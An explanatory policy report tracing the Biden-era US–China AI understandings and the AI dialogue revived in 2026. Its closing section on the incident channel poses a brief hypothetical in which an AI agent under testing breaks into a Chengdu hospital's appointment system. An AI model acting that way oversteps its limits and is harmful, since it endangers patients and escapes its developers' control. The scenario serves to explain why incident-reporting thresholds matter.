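# What became of the Biden-era US–China understandings on AI after January 2025

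## What the two governments had agreed by January 2025

In 2023 and 2024 the United States and China, under Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, reached three understandings on artificial intelligence (AI). They agreed to hold official talks on AI, they backed each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly, and the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these was a treaty, so when Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, either government could keep, ignore or reject any of them without breaking a legal obligation to the other.

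Both governments treated the talks, the resolutions and the nuclear affirmation as a set. After the last Biden–Xi meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, each published a readout, a government's own summary of a meeting, which may differ from the other side's. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) each cover all three in a single paragraph.

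### From Woodside to Lima

The AI talks go back to 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met on the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), both presidents saw a need for their governments to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and ways to make the technology safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), wrote that the presidents had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI", but did not state the purpose of the talks. The Chinese account also lists AI, along with climate change and counternarcotics, as a promising field for cooperation, and never describes it as a danger. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the press that the summit had produced more than 20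 results. The ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) covers the AI talks in one sentence, under global governance.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this "a modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. That seems fair, since the presidents' agreement on counternarcotics came with a working group, while for AI neither government named a ministry, a level of seniority or a schedule.

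Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The next day, Watson (2024) wrote for the US National Security Council, in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, that both leaders had affirmed at Woodside the need to bring government experts together on the risks of advanced AI. This was the American account of Woodside, now attributed to both leaders. The Woodside commitment and the one meeting that followed from it make up the Geneva channel.

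At the United Nations in 2024, each country led one resolution on civilian AI and supported the other's. On 21 March, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, UN news service). It had 123 co-sponsors, including China (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). On 1 July, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. It had over 140 sponsors and passed by consensus with American support.

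The nuclear affirmation, or Lima statement, came last. In a White House briefing after the meeting, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely repeated the Woodside one, with the nuclear sentence as the notable exception. As DW pointed out, the statement came only two months before Trump was due to take office, and Xi told Biden that China was ready to work with a new administration.

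| Date | Event | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, at Woodside, agree on government talks on AI | Geneva channel |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly adopts US-led resolution 78/265; China co-sponsors | 2024 UN resolutions |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva | Geneva channel |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly adopts China-led resolution 78/311; the United States supports it | 2024 UN resolutions |
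| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima statement |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | All three pass to a new US administration |

### What legal weight they carried

Whether a text binds a state depends largely on whether the state meant it to. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, count an undertaking as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. A document with only political or moral weight does not qualify. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act, the declaration on security in Europe that Western and Soviet-bloc governments signed in 1975.

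The United States described its practice more fully to the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that studies and codifies international law. A president can enter into a non-binding exchange under his own authority over foreign relations, without congressional approval. If an instrument could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, the executive must send the text to Congress and, with some exceptions, publish it. One factor in that judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, is the instrument's importance to relations with the other country. But these duties arise only once the instrument exists, and the American account includes no procedure for leaving one. A state normally gives dated notice when it withdraws from a treaty, but it can drop something its president said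 at a summit by no longer mentioning it.

The verbs in the readouts are weak evidence of how binding the understandings were. American drafters usually reserve "agree" for binding texts, and the White House readout from Woodside said Biden and Xi "affirmed" the need for AI talks, where the Chinese ministry wrote "agreed". But the same White House readout said the leaders "agreed" on follow-up diplomacy, and Sullivan used the word about the nuclear point in Lima, and nobody took either remark for a treaty.

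Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the Commission's latest draft definition as chair of its drafting committee. The definition covers written agreements between states (or involving international organizations) that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The committee kept the word "agreement", although the United States had asked the Commission to drop it. The Lima statement fits even this definition awkwardly, since each government published its own account instead of a joint text. Fife acknowledged that unwritten agreements also exist and may or may not be binding.

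The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* says that non-binding instruments can still carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". A president who breaks one risks only his reputation, and the damage is probably smaller when his predecessor made the commitment.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, because Article 10 of the UN Charter gives the Assembly the power to make recommendations, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, describes resolution 78/265 as setting goals and principles without creating rules. The main sponsor can withdraw a draft until the Assembly acts on it, provided nobody has proposed an amendment. After adoption, the sponsor can no longer withdraw the resolution,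 and states can no longer join or leave the list of co-sponsors. A later government can denounce the resolution or vote against its successors, but the text stays on the record with its number and date.

### How a resolution passes

A member state writes a draft resolution, invites others to co-sponsor it and formally submits it, which UN officials call tabling. The Secretariat then circulates it as an "L-document" (L for limited distribution). JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) gives the symbol of China's 2024 draft as A/78/L.86. Under UN guidelines for that session, states could co-sponsor a draft until it was adopted. The published resolution does not list its co-sponsors, but the meeting record does.

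The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, considers draft resolutions on disarmament before they go to the full Assembly. A delegation may therefore vote on the same text twice, some weeks apart.

About 80 percent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a government with considerable objections may still join a consensus because most others want the resolution, while co-sponsoring gives a draft "strong support". American and Chinese co-sponsorship in 2024 was therefore stronger evidence of agreement than consensus alone would have been.

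If a state does want a vote, the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* apply. Any delegation may request a recorded vote, in which the minutes list each country's choice. The Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority and some, including recommendations on international peace and security, by two-thirds. Abstentions do not count toward either total. A delegation can also ask for a separate vote on part of a text, so a government may oppose one paragraph and still support the whole.

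Before or after the vote, delegations may state their reasons in an explanation of vote, though the state that proposed the draft may not explain its vote on it. These statements matter because a vote alone does not show the reasons behind it. A delegation that votes no may object to a single paragraph, to the cost, or to the country that wrote the draft. Governments even force votes for reasons that have little to do with the subject, such as putting pressure on another government over something else. A vote against a resolution that mentions an earlier pledge therefore does not necessarily mean that the government rejects the pledge.

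### Six possible fates

Since nobody has to announce the end of a non-binding understanding, its condition has to come from what governments say and do.

| Fate | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmed | A government endorses the earlier understanding itself | A speech, readout or vote that names the understanding or plainly identifies it, with no reservation on that point |
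| Kept in practice | A government acts as the understanding requires, whether or not it mentions it | Meetings, standing orders or published doctrine that match its terms |
| Dormant | Nobody uses it, but neither government has ended or replaced it | No activity, though at least one side still speaks of it as open or no occasion for using it has arisen |
| Lapsed | Neither government acts on it any longer, and neither has announced its end | Both let clear occasions for using it go by, and neither speaks of resuming it |
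| Disowned | A government that had accepted it rejects it in words or by a formal act | An explicit rejection, or a vote against it with an explanation that leaves no other reading |
| Replaced | The same two governments give its job to a new arrangement | A new agreement on the same subject, after which the old one stays out of use |

These categories can overlap. A government may keep a pledge in practice for years without reaffirming it, and one government may disown a pledge that the other still holds to. A dialogue is easier to end, because either government can stop it by refusing to meet. The text of a UN resolution remains in place, so the only open question is whether a government still supports it. Dormant and lapsed understandings are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on whether there was a real occasion to use them. People can reasonably disagree about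 that.

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions work. A president and the leader of a rival power each publish a statement that neither country will let software order an attack on the other's electricity grid. The president then loses office. His successor says in a speech that "a person, not a machine, will always make that call", but neither he nor his officials ever mention the earlier pledge.

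The successor has not reaffirmed the pledge. He has stated a national policy, which he can change next year without breaking a promise to another country. He has not disowned the pledge either, since nothing in the speech contradicts it. If the military's standing orders still require a human decision, he is keeping the pledge in practice, and the orders are better evidence of that than the speech. He has replaced it only if he and the rival leader make the new statement together. The pledge between the two countries is dormant as long as the rival still cites it. If the rival also stops citing it, and two summits on grid security pass without either side mentioning it, the pledge has lapsed, even though one of the governments still fully agrees with it.

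We can't infer the successor's view of the pledge from his silence. He may agree with it but dislike the man who made it, his speechwriter may never have heard of it, or his advisers may have told him to let it lapse quietly.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the weakness. Suppose a government that still holds to a pledge would leave it out of a given speech 80 percent of the time, and one that had dropped it would do so 95 percent of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and hears a speech that omits the pledge should lower the chance that the government still holds to it from 50 percent to about 46, a change hardly worth reporting. If a journalist then asks directly whether the pledge stands, a government that holds to it might dodge the question 20 percent of the time, and one that had dropped it 90 percent of the time. A dodge would then lower the chance from 46 percent to about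 16.

The first Chinese readout of the Lima meeting, stamped 08:28 on 17 November 2024, includes the nuclear sentence but omits the American text's points about the risks of AI systems and caution with military AI. Both points appear in a second account by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry posted at 12:04. Someone who had read only the first readout might well have concluded that Beijing had refused that language.

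## The Geneva channel and its two years of silence

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 and did not do so again before Trump travelled to Beijing almost exactly two years later. The first eight months of that gap fell under Biden, so the change of president does not fully explain it.

### Before the meeting

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. In its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, the White House promised only that the two sides would exchange views on how each understood and tried to deal with the risks of advanced AI systems.

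American officials kept expectations low. One told reporters that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety" and would not aim at any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). But Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that the official also said the results would influence future rounds, so Washington was planning for more than one meeting.

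The officials also ruled out bargaining over export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had barred companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. An official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that these policies were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was willing to open a channel for discussing them. One reason for going to Geneva, another official said, was that other countries would find the American approach to AI more credible if they saw Washington engaging seriously with Beijing. A Carnegie fellow quoted in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* thought Beijing had a similar motive and wanted to look like a responsible power.

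### Seven hours in a hotel

About nine officials from each country met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The US chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology and security work at the National Security Council (NSC).

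The other Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Neither government listed its defence ministry or its armed forces.

Sources disagree about whether the meeting focused on military AI, and the militaries' absence helps settle the question. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that it did, and the Japan Times reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to avoid nightmares such as a computer starting a nuclear war. But Breaking Defense noted that American officials, briefing the press beforehand, talked about civilian AI safety and never mentioned Washington's campaign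 for responsible military use of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither country put its arms-control officials in charge. The nuclear danger probably came up, but neither side had sent a team that could negotiate about weapons.

### What each government published

The meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decision, which China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) said was expected. Each government issued its own readout. The White House's was a second statement from Watson, dated 15 May. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published it in Chinese and English.

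| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Chairs named | Center and Chhabra | Yang, Center and Chhabra |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
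| Wider aim | Global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework, with the UN in the leading role |
| Future contact | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |
| Date of next meeting | None | None |

Each government published only its own complaint. Watson did not mention export controls, and the Chinese ministry did not mention misuse. How angry the Chinese complaint looks in English depends on the translator. Geopolitechs uses "stern stance" and "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's website, uses "solemn position" and "restrictions and repression". The Chinese wording for the stance, *yanzheng lichang*, is a stock phrase of diplomatic protest, so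 it is poor evidence of the mood at the meeting.

The entries on future contact don't clearly show that both sides wanted to continue, though Geopolitechs read them that way in *A few thoughts on the first Sino-US intergovernmental dialogue on AI* and inferred that a second round was likely. Watson attributed the point about open lines of communication to the United States alone, and the Chinese reference to San Francisco covered everything the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Beijing's name for the event, the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, is better evidence that it expected more, whereas Watson called it just a meeting.

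### Two different conversations

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) gives the usual explanation of why so little came of Geneva. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer adds that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", a deal in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

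People who were there gave similar accounts. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. Officials had described more modest aims to the press. The Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center told NPR that his Chinese counterparts were professional and courteous but "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and sought geopolitical advantage.

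The complaint about export controls is well documented because the Chinese ministry published it. Chinese commentators also treated the controls as central. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), unnamed Chinese experts welcomed the meeting but wanted Washington to give up what they called technological protectionism.

Singer's contrast between the delegations is less well supported. Four of the six Chinese bodies, including the science and industry ministries, were not foreign-policy bodies, although they could have sent generalists. On the American side, Asia Society contradicts Singer, describing the channel as staffed by generalists from the diplomatic service and the NSC and technical expertise as "sorely lacking in Geneva". The Commerce Department could have sent staff who test AI models or staff who run export controls,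 and neither readout names anyone below the chairs. The accounts do agree that the Chinese side, led by a diplomat, wanted to talk about American policy toward China, and that the American side had announced in advance that this policy was not negotiable.

It is harder to say whether the Chinese officials sincerely thought the risks were remote. Sullivan, who oversaw the policy from the White House, told the Los Angeles Times that China was less preoccupied than the United States with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. He said Chinese officials therefore found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract", and that they naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in general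 intelligence or so unaware of its dangers. He thinks China was behind because it could not keep up, not because it had chosen another path.

Former American officials gave these recollections two years after the event, when Washington was debating whether to talk to China again. Center and Remler were both urging caution. They could still be right, but "they did not take it seriously" is a judgement about motive, and the Chinese conduct they describe also fits Sullivan's milder reading.

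### The second round that nobody scheduled

Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and the two governments again published different accounts. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) states that they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) records a discussion of "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety, but does not mention a second round.

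The omission probably does not mean that Sullivan had refused. Peng (2024), writing a month later in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, assumed that both sides had agreed. Still, the agreement was loose. In the same readout, the White House said that the two governments planned a telephone call between military theatre commanders "in the near future", so they could be more definite about timing when they wanted to be.

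No second round took place before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Neither August readout gave a reason for waiting, so any explanation has to be inferred from other evidence.

Timing explains part of the silence. The two governments took six months to get from the Woodside summit to the Geneva talks. A second meeting after the same interval would have fallen in mid-November 2024, after Trump had won the election and within days of the Lima summit. From then on, Chinese officials would have been negotiating with US officials who had about two months left in office.

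The two sides could have met sooner if either had been in a hurry, but China seems not to have been. Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang had accepted the case for cooperation and authorized the talks, but he told the Los Angeles Times that their "level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process. If China saw the danger as distant, it had little reason to press for a second meeting, especially after being told it could discuss the chip controls but not negotiate over them. The Americans may also have lost enthusiasm, given how participants remember the first meeting.

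Practical obstacles explain very little of the silence, because officials could have met by video link, as an unofficial US–China group did for its own second meeting on AI on 7 August 2024. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) records that meeting in *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), where "track two" means talks between people who do not represent their governments. The participants included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

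The two governments discussed AI in August, and the presidents did so again in Lima. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the bilateral talks modest and counts the Lima statement as the most significant advance. Counting it as an outcome of the talks may give the Geneva delegations too much credit, as they had not met for six months by then. Lima also removed some of the pressure for another round, because the presidents had reached a result on AI without one.

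### From January 2025 to April 2026

During the transition, Sullivan told Trump's team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". By his account, they were "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem particularly interested. Sullivan is not a neutral witness, since he had built the channel and served the other party, but later events support his account. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue of May 2026, found that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva.

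Sullivan described a lack of interest rather than a refusal, and Asia Society does not report a decision to end the talks either. It says that the channel and the State Department post that Center had held "did not survive the U.S. political transition", mainly because they depended on generalists instead of an institution with technical knowledge and authority over advanced AI. This is a good explanation of why the channel was so easy to drop, since no office was left whose job it was to arrange another meeting when the people changed. It does not explain why Trump's officials never gave the job to somebody else, or the eight months of silence while the original people were still in office.

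Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but no formal talks on AI risks followed. A presidential meeting was the natural occasion to revive the channel, since an earlier one had led to it.

The calls to resume the dialogue came from people outside government. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called directly for reviving the official talks on AI. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation against catastrophic AI risks. On the American side, Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued in January that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. Zhao's remark was not an offer from the Chinese government, but it may have been a signal, since the academy is a state institution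 and Beijing sometimes lets scholars float ideas that it is not ready to propose itself.

Unofficial talks continued throughout. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which MacCarthy and Schonander credit with helping to prepare for the Geneva talks. The dialogue led to a 2026 Brookings report on the risks of non-state groups using AI. Such talks keep people acquainted and produce common vocabulary, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

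The Trump administration was still making hostile public statements about Chinese AI at the end of this period. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training their own systems on those models' output, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. By then the White House was already changing its mind, because Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems.

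### Dormant, lapsed or disowned

In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week after Geneva by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Manoj Harjani wrote that a Trump administration would probably be more aggressive toward China on AI and might suspend the talks. He was roughly right about the result, but no talks were under way for Trump to suspend. Trump inherited a channel with no date or agenda for another meeting, only a promise to meet "at an appropriate time". Of the 24 months between Geneva and Trump's trip to Beijing, about 8 fell under Biden and 16 under Trump. We can't know whether a Democratic successor would have held the second round, though Sullivan's advice suggests that it would at least have been considered.

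The channel was dormant when Trump took office. The Chinese ministry had announced a second round five months earlier, and both governments had mentioned the Geneva talks in Lima two months earlier.

By April 2026 the Geneva channel had probably lapsed. The American envoy's post was gone, the new administration had shown no interest in the transition, and the presidents had met in Busan without restarting it. On 10 May 2026 a senior administration official told reporters that the two countries "should establish a channel of communication" on AI and that its form was undecided. This wording suggests that the administration did not think it already had one.

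The dialogue was arguably dormant even then. The phrase "an appropriate time" set no deadline, and Zhao's call for a revival shows that at least one scholar in a state institution still saw the dialogue as something to return to. An offer from the Chinese government in 2025 to hold the second round would be conclusive evidence that it was dormant.

"Disowned" has the least support of the three descriptions. It requires an explicit rejection, and Sullivan, who had every reason to report one, spoke only of indifference. A refusal by one of Trump's officials during 2025 would change that assessment, but they had little reason to refuse when they could ignore the channel without giving an explanation.

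## The dialogue opened in 2026: revival or replacement

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials held those talks in New York on 20 September, more than two years after the Geneva talks. The two governments formally established a dialogue later that week, with another exchange to follow in November. Whether this revived the old channel or replaced it depends mainly on who ran the new talks and what each government called them.

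### The Beijing summit in May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the first American news of an AI agreement came out in interviews. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors (such as criminal gangs). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* printed his remarks next to a Fox News interview in which Trump sounded much less certain. Asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered "That could be", then said it was hard to put on guardrails while competing.

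The White House published a fact sheet on the trip on 17 May. The Telegraph India's summary, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but no AI dialogue. Beijing formally announced the dialogue two days later, and only because a reporter asked. Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, in English, as saying that the presidents had agreed to "launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI".

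The gap in the fact sheet may be there because there was little to list. The trade board already had a name and a function, while the scope and format of the AI talks were still unclear. The gap probably does not mean that Washington was lukewarm. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent ranked the AI talks among the three most important achievements of the trip.

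Bessent also forecast that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, between mid-June and mid-July. China did not confirm this at the time, and the talks began after about 18 weeks. Neither government is known to have explained the delay. Relations over AI worsened in the meantime, as American officials and companies accused Chinese firms of copying American models to build their products, and Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

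Chinese expectations in May were broader than Bessent's protocol. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, told AFP that the topics might be wider than in 2024 and could include AI's effect on youth employment. In remarks carried by TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he also suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, which is what happened.

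### New York and Washington in September

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Much of what they announced that evening concerned tariffs, but Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security, and that the forum would be called the "US-China AI dialogue". Greer said that export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussions, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

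The Chinese side was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). On 24 September, however, China's commerce ministry told reporters that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's Fortune report *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

That same morning, a few hours before he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that superintelligence (his administration's new term for AI) would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" (Arab News, *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*). He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always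 under human control".

Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy were not fully consistent. They may have been more consistent than they looked, because Trump was resisting limits on AI, and a promise to warn the other government about an accident doesn't limit what anyone may build. But Trump's remark makes it hard to see the September talks as a negotiation over restraints.

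The White House published another fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese State Council published its own text on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews staff, quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
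|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two sides agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

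The passages match almost clause for clause except for the name of the technology, so officials very likely agreed on the wording beforehand. Unlike the Geneva readouts, neither passage contains a complaint about the other side.

The difference over dates is probably loose drafting. Strictly, "by November" means before the month begins, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) read it as referring to the presidents' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that month.

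The difference over the name was deliberate. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". This was a polite refusal to adopt the term, and the State Council's text kept "AI" throughout.

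### Was there an exchange in November?

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him on "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". It was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

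At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie called joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to a summary in etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), a Hong Kong news item. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include model testing or human authority over decisions as specific areas of work. Bessent was describing what the Americans wanted to discuss, and Beijing had not publicly agreed to that list.

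Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese account from Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and again said AI must stay under human control. The White House had not yet released a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a day or so later. On 20 November, Bessent reported what he called an agreement on human involvement in military decisions (the Shenzhen understanding). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that the White House had not answered a request for further comment by publication.

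Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September. After the summit he told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not say which regulations he meant.

The Shenzhen summit could itself count as the exchange due in November, since the presidents discussed AI there. However, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported on 21 November that the two sides would hold the next round as a separate meeting on 27 November, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participant list, partly online. The article calls the date officially confirmed but does not quote either government on it, and no second source for the date has emerged. The date was also the Friday after Thanksgiving, an awkward day for American officials.

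Whether the meeting took place on 27 November is unconfirmed. No list of participants is known, and no readout.

This does not show that the governments cancelled it. Their trade officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry spoke about it on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. With a similar delay, news of an AI meeting on 27 November would have come out in early December. If the AI dialogue gets as much publicity as the trade board, silence well into the winter would be a bad sign.

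Outside experts had not expected much from the November round. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### The incident channel

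The incident channel is the dialogue's most concrete result, but little about how it would work is public. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and on 10 November, more than six weeks later, Bessent was still describing it as something they were setting up. EconoTimes found on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning. Bessent's and Trump's remarks after Shenzhen, as reported in the press, did not supply these details.

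Even the rough description of an incident has varied. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents affecting national security. The September texts refer to SI or AI incidents without qualification, which taken literally would include a chatbot giving bad medical advice. By November, Bessent was talking about "serious" incidents.

A hypothetical case shows why the threshold matters. An American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, when the agent breaks into a Chengdu hospital's appointment system. The company notices the next day. Unless a law or agreement requires the company to report the incident to Washington, the American government may not know there is anything to tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need such reporting rules at home.

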